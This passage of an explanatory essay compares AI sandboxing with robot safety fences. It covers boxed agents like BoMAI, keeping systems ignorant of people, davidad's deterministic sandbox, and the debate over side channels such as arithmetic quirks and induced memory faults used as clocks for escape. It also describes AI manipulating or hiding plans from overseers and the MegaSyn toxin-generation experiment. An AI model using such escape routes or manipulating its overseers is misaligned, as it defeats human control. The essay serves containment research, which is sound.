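The symbol ν̂(i) stands for the model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode i. In words, designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, plan only with benign models. To do this they make β small enough. The theorem depends on three main assumptions:

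1. The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers.
2. Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment.
3. No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption is reasonable in theory, but it makes BoMAI impossible to run. To be sure of including the true environment, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside a huge number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable" and hope it will help others design practical versions.

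The second assumption is the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of programs that learn to play simple games and control simulated robots. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and measured its size by the width of its widest layer. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks, but the pattern was loose. Of two tasks with 24 variables, one needed a width of 400 and the other 1,600, and a task with two variables needed a wider network than a task with three. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of that kind and don't claim to have settled the matter.

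The third assumption depends more on engineering and money. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure in either vacuum rises unexpectedly, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, with the operator inside. They argue that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and that a nation or large company could afford the room, though few chemicals companies would probably want one.

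Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem gives no limit on how late episode i₀ might come. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument, which they call "hand-waving". They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, but a safety engineer would not accept a gate on a robot cell if it were guaranteed only to start working at some unknown time.

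The theorem also doesn't guarantee that BoMAI's answers are correct. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so if the operator can't recognise a mistake, a convincing wrong answer earns as much as a right one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. For example, they could use a later episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This is a sensible way to deal with a faulty proof, but it is less reassuring if the wrong answer was a recipe that a factory has already followed.

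Unlike the arrangement in the robot argument, BoMAI also puts a person, the operator, inside the enclosure. The operator is there to judge BoMAI's work, not for safety. Some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a human judge, although an automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple ones. A second person, the *mentor*, chooses BoMAI's actions during some episodes so that BoMAI can learn from them, and BoMAI keeps a set of possible models of how the mentor chooses. BoMAI therefore has a human model by design, so if the door works, it doesn't depend on BoMAI being ignorant about people.

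### What a system loses by working alone

BoMAI's operator is inside the room because some of the work requires one, so BoMAI doesn't meet the fourth cage condition, that the work can go on with nobody inside. A welding robot meets it easily, because a person standing next to the arm would add nothing to the weld.

Even so, some factories prefer robots without fences. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collaborative robots usually need no additional safety measures. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* presents them as a quick way to start automating, since they are easy to program and can go straight into existing production areas. IFR's *Collaborative Robots* recommends them where the work changes often, as in small batches and factories that make many different products.

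Their share of the market has grown quickly. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, a trade report on IFR data, gives these figures:

| Year | New collaborative robots | Share of new industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just over 11,000 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | over 57,000 | over 10% |
| 2024 | over 64,500 | nearly 12% |

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, but it gives no collaborative share for that year. The shares also don't measure how many fences factories have removed, because a collaborative robot that carries a sharp tool may still need a guard, and some traditional robots have light curtains or scanners instead of a fence. The figures do show that most new robots are still traditional and that a growing minority of buyers want a robot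 that can work among people.

Those buyers can do without a fence because collaborative robots limit their own force, which provides part of the protection a fence would. The AI counterpart would be a system that is safe to use among people even without a sandbox. But the sandbox was attractive because it let developers put off building such a system. If they remove the sandbox before building that system, they are more like a factory that takes down the fence around an ordinary welding robot.

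Isolation usually limits an AI system more than it limits a welding robot. Without a network, the system can't look up anything newer than its stored data. Without tools, it can recommend an action but can't carry it out. Without users, it gets no instructions, and nobody tells it when an answer was wrong. Conitzer notes that a sandbox that allowed no interaction would be useless, except to test whether the AI could get out. Lampson's confined program also keeps a link to the customer who called it. Developers therefore have to decide how much access to allow. A system that knows nothing about people has further limitations, which come from its training and would remain if someone opened the sandbox.

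Babcock and colleagues divided containment into three levels by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as using an ordinary software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI down or makes it harder to develop, and heavy containment severely reduces its performance or usefulness. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research of the time, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything stronger. They also thought it probably wouldn't be enough for an AI that had demonstrated it could improve itself. Developers would then have to accept a heavier burden just as the AI was becoming more valuable to use.

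More recent writing on AI agents tends to take access for granted. Brooker's customer-service agent can't give a refund without reaching the refund system, and the robots that worry Barez work in homes and hospitals, where their purpose is contact with people. Neither of these 2026 pieces is a survey of how much access companies typically give their agents, but both suggest that a sealed sandbox would make many of the jobs people now have in mind for AI impossible.

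Defenders of confinement can reply that technical work is different. Mathematicians can give a system a problem and read the proof later, and the refrigerant system needs only a list of requirements at the start and a way to deliver its file at the end. If the chemists take a week to make and test each compound, spending half an hour carrying files in and out by hand lengthens the cycle by about 0.3%. An agent that uses outside tools a hundred times an hour couldn't work this way, because half an hour for each use would add 50 hours to every hour of work.

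This is a good reply, and it means the fourth cage condition can hold for some domain-restricted systems. Developers can also put some tools inside the sandbox, such as a program that simulates chemical reactions or a stored copy of a database. Lampson's rule still applies to these tools, so each one must be either confined or trustworthy. Someone also has to bring in updates for them.

How much isolation slows the work also depends on how long the rest of each cycle takes. If the company bought an automated laboratory that could make and test a compound in an hour, the same half hour spent carrying files would lengthen each cycle by 50%. The chemists would then have a strong reason to connect the system directly to the laboratory.

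## Does keeping a system ignorant of people make the sandbox safer?

A welding robot needs a fence because it cannot recognise people and could injure them, but supporters of domain-restricted AI systems treat the same inability as a second safeguard alongside the sandbox. Robot cells offer no evidence that this inability makes a system safer, so the case for it has to rest on arguments and experiments about AI.

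Ignorance of people should make it harder for a system to manipulate them, but it probably makes harm by neglect more likely. A system manipulates people when it gets them to act against their own interests, for example by writing a report that persuades a chemist to skip a test. To do this, it has to predict how they will react. Harm by neglect, the only one of the two that the welding robot can do, happens when a system carries out its task and damages something that nobody told it to protect. A system that is ignorant of people can't allow for needs it has never come across.

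### Manipulation and neglect

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant list ways an AI system might act against its developers' wishes, such as breaking into protected computers, hiding its plans or manipulating people outright. All of these are much easier for a system with a good model of human psychology, because it can predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions.

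The argument is mainly about accidents in building the system. Developers with a sound design for a safe AI system might make a coding error and build something slightly different, so they should prefer a design whose slight variations are also safe. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a small error could turn a system with an accurate human model into one that uses the model to manipulate people. In one of their examples, a plus sign that should have been a minus makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against those preferences using a detailed model of them.

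This is a good argument, but it shows only that manipulating people becomes harder. It also barely addresses the risk of a system breaking into computers through purely technical flaws, which it could find by studying software alone.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system kept ignorant of people can neglect things people care about. When people write out a goal, they usually leave some of those things out. The chemists in the refrigerant example gave their system four requirements, none about poison. Suppose 1,000 compounds meet all four and 200 of them are poisonous to breathe. The system has no toxicology data, so it can't use toxicity to rule them out. If it chooses at random among the 1,000, it has a one-in-five chance of recommending a poisonous compound. Training on ordinary text would expose a system to the fact that people breathe, but wouldn't guarantee that it took that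 fact into account.

The chemists can add a fifth requirement, such as a limit on the result of a standard toxicity test, but they have to think of it first. The system then needs data about which substances harm living bodies. Each requirement added this way makes the system a little less ignorant. That may often be worthwhile, because toxicity data contain much less about how to fool a chemist than novels or emails do.

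### STEM AI and its author's doubts

Hubinger's STEM AI, the model limited to science, engineering and mathematics, takes the idea furthest. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he combines restricted training with transparency tools, which developers would use to look inside the model and check that its computation stays within those subjects. He expects a system with no model of humans to be much less able to trick people.

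However, restricted training alone doesn't make him confident. For every proposal, he asks whether people would like the result if a model pursued its training goal perfectly, which he calls outer alignment. He thinks the answer for STEM AI is probably no. The best possible model for solving scientific problems would probably seek things that are useful for almost any goal, and so come into conflict with people. This could happen even if the model didn't know or care about people, which makes it an extreme case of neglect.

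He also asks about inner alignment, meaning whether training produces a model that pursues the intended goal. He hopes that a model which never considers anything outside its subject won't develop the dangerous behaviour in practice. He thinks this isn't quite enough, partly because such a model might build other models without the restriction. He suggests that developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or allow only searches that ignore long-term consequences. A model that has never had to represent people, who pursue goals themselves, may be easier to keep within either limit. He leaves open which limit would be right.

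Hubinger has mixed views on how useful STEM AI would be. Solving some purely technical problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, could bring enormous economic and medical benefits. But a company could not use STEM AI for most other work. In particular, it could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, which Hubinger considers important, because that requires thinking about people and what they want. Of his 11 proposals, STEM AI is the only one he says cannot do this. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without helping researchers control it.

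### Keeping facts out of a computation

All of this assumes that developers can keep a system ignorant. Lampson doubted that anyone could find every route by which information leaks out of a computer. The AI researcher who writes as davidad argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that it is much easier to control what information gets in. People outside a computer can time its operations, listen to it or measure its magnetic field, because everything that happens in it sends out physical traces. A program inside has no microphone, and if it runs as a pure mathematical function, it receives only its inputs.

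The argument depends on determinism, which means that the same program with the same inputs always gives the same result. Suppose two computers run a deterministic program on identical data, one in Paris and one on a ship. If both compute correctly, they produce identical results, so nothing in the result can depend on where the computer was. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives the general limit:

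I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

Here W is the state of the outside world, D is everything that goes into the computation, including the program's own code, and M is the resulting trained model. I measures how much information one variable carries about another. M can contain no more information about W than D does. If D contains no information about human psychology, neither does M, however capable the system becomes.

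To apply this to real systems, davidad sets two conditions:

1. The training data would have been just as likely in a very different universe. His example is one in which octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and long-superseded picture of the atom.
2. The sandbox removes every source of variation between runs. The program gets no clock, no network and no random numbers, and it runs on memory that corrects its own errors.

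Go meets the first condition very well. A program that learns by playing against itself receives only the rules and the results of its own games, and the octopuses could have supplied the same data. davidad suggests this may be why many people feel such a program could never become dangerous, however well it played. He also proposes a simulator of simple physics with randomly shaped solid objects, which would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier.

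The refrigerant system fails the first condition badly. Its data describe real molecules, and atoms that obeyed the Bohr model would give different boiling points. The system wouldn't necessarily learn psychology, but it lacks the strict guarantee that the Go program has. Its developers have to argue case by case that their chemical data reveal too little about people to matter.

Davidad's sandbox keeps facts about people out of the computation, as a fence keeps people out of a robot cell. In that respect, it is closer to a robot cell than an ordinary sandbox is. But he does not promise the same separation for the output. He writes that if people read it, its influence on them could have effects that are hard to avoid or even notice.

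### Objections about numbers and hardware

Readers of the post replied that a program can learn something about its computer from the computer's arithmetic. Computers round off numbers, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. With only three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A program that totals a long list could therefore detect how its computer had divided the list among processors. One reader added that each choice in how a computer stores numbers, such as how many digits it keeps and how it treats very small values or minus zero, reveals a few more bits of information. Together, these might identify the type of machine and show which flaws to look for.

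davidad answered that binary arithmetic is so natural that alien computers would probably use it too, and he guessed that at least a tenth of them would share our treatment of very small numbers. He accepted that developers should filter out one kind of special value whose behaviour differs between manufacturers. Neither side could say how many bits a system would need. In any case, these clues are about computers. They might help a system attack its sandbox, but they would be very little help in fooling a chemist.

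Others pointed out that real hardware makes mistakes. Cosmic rays can flip a bit in memory, and error correction makes this rarer without eliminating it. davidad replied with an estimate. He cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at one to three million device-hours. The expected number of faults is then:

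- at the low end, 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.0002
- at the high end, 20 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 3,000,000 = 0.06

Most training runs of that size would therefore have no memory faults. Developers now train on a larger scale, and runs with a hundred times as many device-hours would average between 0.02 and 6 faults. But davidad's second reply, that a bit flipped by a cosmic ray is random, doesn't depend on scale. Even a very clever program could learn nothing about life on Earth from such a bit.

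The second reply is weaker if a program can cause faults on purpose. One reader suggested that a program might use memory errors it had induced as a crude clock. Many known attacks that let a program read data it shouldn't see depend on precise timing, so such a clock might make them possible again. The reader didn't claim that this trick would work, only that nobody could rule out something like it. davidad argued that these attacks use functions such as clocks, which his sandbox doesn't provide. The reader found this circular, since the dispute was about whether developers can find and remove every source of variation.

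davidad has some evidence that they can get close. Blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers at once, already run programs that must give exactly the same result on every machine. Training a large AI system this way would take more effort because it uses many graphics processors in parallel, but he thinks that a laboratory could do it without a noticeable loss of speed. He was "prepared to bet the farm" that a task-specific system would learn no virology through side channels if its developers made a decent effort. He also said that laboratories don't do this by default.

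A later post, *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), went further, putting the probability of such learning at zero and claiming no loss of performance. Zero is too confident for a claim that depends on hardware working correctly. The performance claim is also doubtful, because it covers only the second condition. Making a computation deterministic may reduce performance very little, but training only on data that silicon octopuses could have produced excludes most of what a chemicals company would want to know.

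### What technical data give away

Even with a perfect sandbox, a system can learn about people from its permitted data. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an AI that designs a public transport network, a task that is hard even to state without describing passengers. They add that abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever designed them.

The refrigerant task has traces of this kind. The chemists want a liquid that boils at temperatures suited to keeping food cold and preferably doesn't burn. Their tables cover the compounds that somebody had a reason to measure. A very capable system might infer that its users live in air that supports fire, and perhaps something about their industry. That falls far short of knowing how to flatter a chemist. This leak of information about people seems unavoidable but small, provided that the data contain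 only tables of measurements. If the developers added scientific papers, the system would also see how people argue, excuse weak results and try to convince reviewers.

Small clues can still reveal a missing fact when combined. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could work out a fact that never appears in its training data. They gave five cities, including Paris, code names and further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about distances and directions between these cities and others with ordinary names. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. That distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance to a second city leaves at most two possible points, and a distance to a third usually determines which is correct. To make the task harder, the researchers added errors to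 the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

No single statement identified City 50337, but the model could often identify it as Paris or place it in France, and could answer questions about the local food. It did so without writing out any reasoning, so nobody could have watched it reach the conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in four other tasks, such as estimating a coin's bias from individual flips or writing down a mathematical function from only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. But performance was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some of the functions at all.

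This is evidence against simply deleting sentences that state a dangerous fact. It is weaker evidence about a system that has never read about people, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Sydney and Paris were and what the French eat. It only used the distances to identify which of the places it had learned about had a new name. A chemistry system would have no such facts to match its clues against, and would have to build its model of people from the clues alone.

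Later researchers have found other ways models learn more than their training examples state. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained to write insecure computer code could afterwards identify its code as insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. In another, a model trained to answer with 19th-century bird names began to behave more generally as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes work in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on examples that confirmed only the reliable ones. This matters for a system trained on scientific papers, because learning which authors to believe already means learning a little about people.

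### Experiments with filtered training data

Researchers have also tested ignorance by removing a subject from the training data and measuring what the model can still do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), filtering the data to try to remove biological knowledge that someone could misuse. Their first filter searched for terms from a specialist vocabulary list, and about 91% of documents passed it without further checks. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A gentler version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a second program, which kept those it classified as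 harmless and discarded only 4.96%.

The researchers measured the effect with a four-option multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had their models judge each answer without seeing the others. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

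Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size, which should reassure anyone who worries that larger models will work out what is missing.

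Narrower filtering seems to achieve much less. *Under the Influence* (2026) removed the text that supported particular facts and then tested models on those facts. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points for a model trained on web text and 3.2 for one trained on Wikipedia. Only 52 of the 601 facts in one test, and 261 of the 3,221 in the other, were learned by the unfiltered model but missed by the filtered one. The drop may be small partly because the questions were multiple-choice, and a model can sometimes guess by elimination. Even so, removing a whole subject seems to leave a model with far fewer clues than removing single facts does.

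Subjects overlap, though, so it is hard to remove one without removing parts of others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) aimed to remove biology from Wikipedia, where it makes up 3.7% of the tokens. Its stronger filter also removed chemistry, medicine and earth science, because articles on those subjects were the most likely to contain biology. The refrigerant system would need to train on chemistry. *DETER* (2026) makes the general point that filtering controls which documents a model trains on, which is only a proxy for what the model learns from them.

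Models that learn from something other than human writing may be the most promising case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on protein sequences, which contain no conversation or argument. The researchers withheld viral sequences from training and compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements on viral proteins. On a scale of how well the two rankings matched, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one, a real but partial loss. Later training can also restore some of an excluded ability, so developers have to keep control of what a system learns afterwards.

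These experiments are encouraging for biology and medicine, but knowledge of people may be harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies of filtering for toxic language, where filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that need no precise knowledge. Understanding people looks more like the second kind. Nearly every story, email and news report contains something about how people think, so developers can't remove it by discarding 9% of the documents. They would have to build the training set from technical data alone, as the chemicals company does. None of these experiments tested that approach to exclude human psychology, or measured whether the resulting model was worse at manipulating people.

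O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could answer questions about a subject they had never learned if they were given the relevant text. The models did well on 1,000 questions the researchers wrote, each accompanied by a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A sandbox's operators therefore need to take as much care with its inputs during use as with its training data. If the chemists paste in an email thread to explain what they want, the system has some material about people to work with, even if its training contained none.

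### What ignorance costs in oversight

The sharpest disagreement about keeping a system ignorant of people concerns supervision. Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed supervision in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah began with the view that a system's knowledge of people depends mostly on its task. On that view, a system that does physics would learn little about people even if people trained it, while one that sells things would have to learn a lot.

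Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Trainers can judge only a system's results, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judgements about good reasoning contain a lot of information about the people who make them, and the system will pick some of it up. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made the number up. For a sales system, he thought it might add 1%.

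Shah's main objection follows from the same point. Developers who insist on keeping a system ignorant of people can't supervise its reasoning, because a system supervised that way is likely to learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them. He thinks such supervision could make AI much safer. The chemicals company can avoid the problem by scoring only the measured properties of each compound, but those scores won't correct a bad habit of reasoning that happens to produce good refrigerants.

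Garrabrant argued that keeping a system ignorant of people makes another kind of supervision possible. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a model and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a model already thinking about people meant to help or manipulate them. If a system is supposed to know nothing about people, any sign that it is thinking about them is a reason to stop it. The sandbox would then have a trigger almost as simple as an interlock's, but the tools for detecting such thinking don't yet exist in the form he had in mind.

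They also differed on how long ignorance would last. Shah agreed that it lowers the risk from a system somewhat more capable than people, because the system would probably fail if it tried to turn on people it knew nothing about. If the system were vastly more capable, he would be much more afraid of the ignorant kind. It might seek more resources, study its surroundings to get them, and learn about people very quickly, without having been taught to do what they want. Garrabrant said he didn't want to rely on ignorance forever either.

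Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expected the approach to work. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore it because he was dissatisfied with every alternative, while Shah thought a plan built on human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers can do that without making a system ignorant of people.

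## How can a sealed system's output hurt people far away or years later?

Even a system that knows only physics and engineering has to give its results to somebody to be useful. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers raised this problem for a much more ambitious form of confinement, in which developers build very intelligent AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the system to get anything from it, and whatever they observe has already left the simulation and begun to affect them.

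Chalmers was thinking mainly of AI far more intelligent than any person, which might persuade its keepers to let it out. He therefore wanted to keep information about people from reaching it, as Kumar and Garrabrant later did, though he doubted that this would hold such a system for long. He still favoured simulated worlds for the earlier, weaker systems, because developers could study them before giving them access to the real world. An AI with a body could injure people and compete with them for space and energy, and he thought a simulation would prevent this, roughly as a fence does with a robot.

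The refrigerant system doesn't have to persuade anybody. The chemists already plan to open its file, and if they like the numbers they will make the compound. Whether that can hurt anyone depends on the first two cage conditions, that harm travels by contact and that engineers can calculate the machine's reach. A design file differs from a robot arm in three relevant ways:

- It is informational, so it harms nobody until someone acts on it.
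- It is remote, because anyone with a copy can build what it describes, anywhere.
- It is delayed, because a defect may appear long after the operators have switched the system off.

Harm can be informational, remote or delayed without being all three. A wrong dose on a hospital screen can hurt the patient in that room within a minute, so the harm is informational but neither remote nor delayed. A bad weld that cracks after ten years causes delayed harm, but the fault is in the metal, not in any information.

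### From a file to somebody's lungs

Suppose the system recommends one of the 200 compounds that meet all four of the chemists' requirements but are poisonous to breathe. The harm then takes several steps:

1. The system writes a file with the recipe.
2. A chemist follows the recipe and makes a few grams, to measure the boiling point and pressure.
3. The measurements match the predictions, so the company builds a production line.
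4. An appliance maker fills its refrigerators with the compound.
5. A pipe cracks in somebody's kitchen, and the people in the room breathe the vapour.

The poison can't hurt anyone until the chemist makes the first few grams, and by then the computer has finished its work. The injury itself fits the energy view of accidents, since the vapour harms people through a chemical exchange with their bodies. But the computer uses about as much electricity to write a poisonous recipe as a harmless one, so an energy limit at the edge of the sandbox, like the ones for collaborative robots, couldn't block only the poisonous recipe.

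Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software in dangerous machinery for nearly 40 years, wrote in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that software contributes to accidents by controlling something else that can do damage. Software itself cannot burn or explode, and it "does not release energy; it simply releases bits". She describes this control as a loop in which any part can be a person. A controller compares the state of a process with its goals and sends commands to actuators, which carry them out, while sensors report the results back to the controller.

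The welding robot's controller also outputs only bits, which motors turn into the movement of a heavy arm. The fence protects people because it surrounds the arm. A fence around only the controller would protect nobody, and the chemicals company has done something close to this. Its sandbox contains the program that chooses the compound, but the chemists, production line and appliance maker that carry out the choice are outside it.

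According to Leveson, the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control is a wrong model of the process. If flight software registers a stall when there is none, its attempt to recover can endanger the aircraft. The refrigerant system may model molecules very well, but it has no model of a kitchen with people in it. Leveson also traces virtually all software accidents to unsafe requirements. In the hundreds she has looked at, she has never found one where the requirements were complete, correct and safe but the programmers implemented them badly. This is one expert's experience and not a statistical sample, but it fits the refrigerant case well. The four requirements don't mention poison, so a system that meets them perfectly can still recommend a poisonous refrigerant.

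Her column is about software that runs physical machinery. A design file exerts looser control, because the chemists are free to ignore it, but she allows for human actuators, so her argument extends fairly easily to a file. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), from the same research group at MIT, also treats safety as a problem of control. It argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. The energy view still explains well how a robot arm can injure a person, but it leaves out losses that begin with wrong information.

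### Forty thousand molecules overnight

A drug company has shown how dangerous a file produced by a program with no model of humans can be. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, was invited to a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons to speak about how drug-design AI might be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes what the firm did next.

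The program MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them by their predicted effects on the body. Normally, a molecule gains points for a useful effect and loses points for predicted toxicity. In work published in 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring so that toxicity also earned points. They otherwise used ordinary materials, including open-source data and a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in the training data. Many were new, and the models predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the nerve agent the researchers had used for comparison.

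The researchers made none of these molecules. They already felt uneasy about having run the program, so they didn't check whether a chemist could make the molecules, and they didn't use the computer to narrow down the list. The toxicity ratings are therefore predictions, and nobody knows how many of them are right. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such a quick supply of candidates could still speed up making a weapon. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes a sensible middle view, that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program but didn't show that any particular molecule was toxic.

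People reversed MegaSyn's scoring on purpose, so the experiment isn't an example of AI doing harm by accident. It matters to the robot argument because a sandbox would have changed little. MegaSyn needed neither a model of how people think nor a network connection to generate its list. Even in a perfect sandbox, it would have produced the same 40,000 molecules, and the danger would have depended on who opened the file and what they did with it.

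The result also complicates the case for keeping an AI ignorant of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a reversed sign in a system with a detailed model of human preferences. MegaSyn had no such model, but it had data about what kills living things, and a change of sign turned it from a program that avoids poisons into one that searches for them. The chemicals company would need similar data to rule out poisonous refrigerants, and somebody else could use that data to find poisons. The company should probably still add the data, since recommending a poison by accident is the more pressing problem, but it would then have to control who can change the scoring.

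Urbina and his colleagues could easily erase their 40,000 molecules. As they recognised, they couldn't erase the knowledge of how to generate them again.

### One file, many factories

A robot arm can hurt only people near its base. A company that wants welding robots in ten factories has to buy ten robots and guard each one, while a single design file can serve all ten factories. Suppose a chemist sends such a file to a colleague at another plant. That plant can make the compound from the recipe without any connection to the system that wrote it, then sell the compound to customers who have never heard of the sandbox. Any risk from the compound falls on the people near it, however far they are from the original computer.

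Companies guard their recipes, which slows copying. But a company that wants to stop competitors from selling its new compound will often patent it, and the patent has to describe publicly how to make it. Even if the recipe stays secret, the product still travels to wherever it is sold.

People can also copy a design into a setting where nobody has tested it. Leveson gives the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Similarly, a compound that is safe in the sealed pipes of a refrigerator might not be safe in a spray can, which empties all of it into the room. The chemists can't calculate how far the effects of their file will reach by studying refrigerators, because they don't know what else people will use the compound for.

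A factory has a similar problem when it moves a robot, but engineers can repeat their measurements and reposition the gate to match. It would also be hard to install a heavy robot in a new building without anyone at the factory noticing, whereas a file can reach a new user without its developers ever finding out.

### A refrigerant that passed its tests

The best-known chemical design with a delayed defect is a refrigerant. It shows that a defect can appear after competent people have tested a design. People designed it without any AI, so it is not evidence that an AI system would do the job worse.

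In the 1920s refrigerators generally ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, which are toxic and corrosive, or on butane, which burns easily. According to Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?*, General Motors asked Thomas Midgley to find a refrigerant safe enough for the home. Invention & Technology describes how he and Albert Henne, a chemist at the company, tested compounds for boiling point, flammability and toxicity. The compound later sold as Freon boiled in the middle of the range they wanted, didn't burn and wasn't poisonous.

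Midgley and his colleagues were a bit lucky with the animal tests. According to Salem Press, they made their first sample, which did the animals no harm, from a pure batch of one ingredient. The less pure material would also have given off toxic gases. Midgley presented Freon to the American Chemical Society in 1930, inhaling some as a demonstration. Production began that December, and customers bought more than a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) in 1931. In *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*, Edelmann credits him with making refrigerators cheaper and safer, and thinks he may have saved many lives this way.

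Freon was the first of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Most of the later dates here come from a review of CFC research, *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). In the early 1970s James Lovelock found CFCs in every air sample he tested from a research ship in the North and South Atlantic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom might destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts.

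Molina made the discovery in 1973, 43 years after Midgley's demonstration. Science History Institute's *Mario Molina* says the warnings "often fell on deaf ears". In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals, and the worldwide phase-out of CFCs followed in 2010. The 2013 review projects that the ozone layer will recover by 2065. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the air after people stop making them. Their levels had stopped rising by the mid-1990s, but EBSCO reports that scientists expected the chemicals to take about another century to disappear.

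Probably no test in 1930 could have revealed this. Sydney Chapman published his theory of how the ozone layer forms in 1931, when Freon was already on sale, and the first theories of how human activity could destroy it came about 40 years later. Even Molina and Rowland did not foresee that the damage would appear first over the Antarctic, far from where most CFCs were used. People also found new uses for CFCs. In 1974 about 70% of the world's production went into spray cans, so a test that covered only refrigerators would have missed most of the material.

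Freon could well have met the chemists' four requirements, none of which mentions ozone. They would certainly reject it today because its damage to ozone is well known, but they can only write requirements for types of harm that somebody has already discovered. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs such as Freon in refrigerators, don't harm ozone. They turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and by 2013 a growing number of countries wanted the Montreal Protocol to limit them too.

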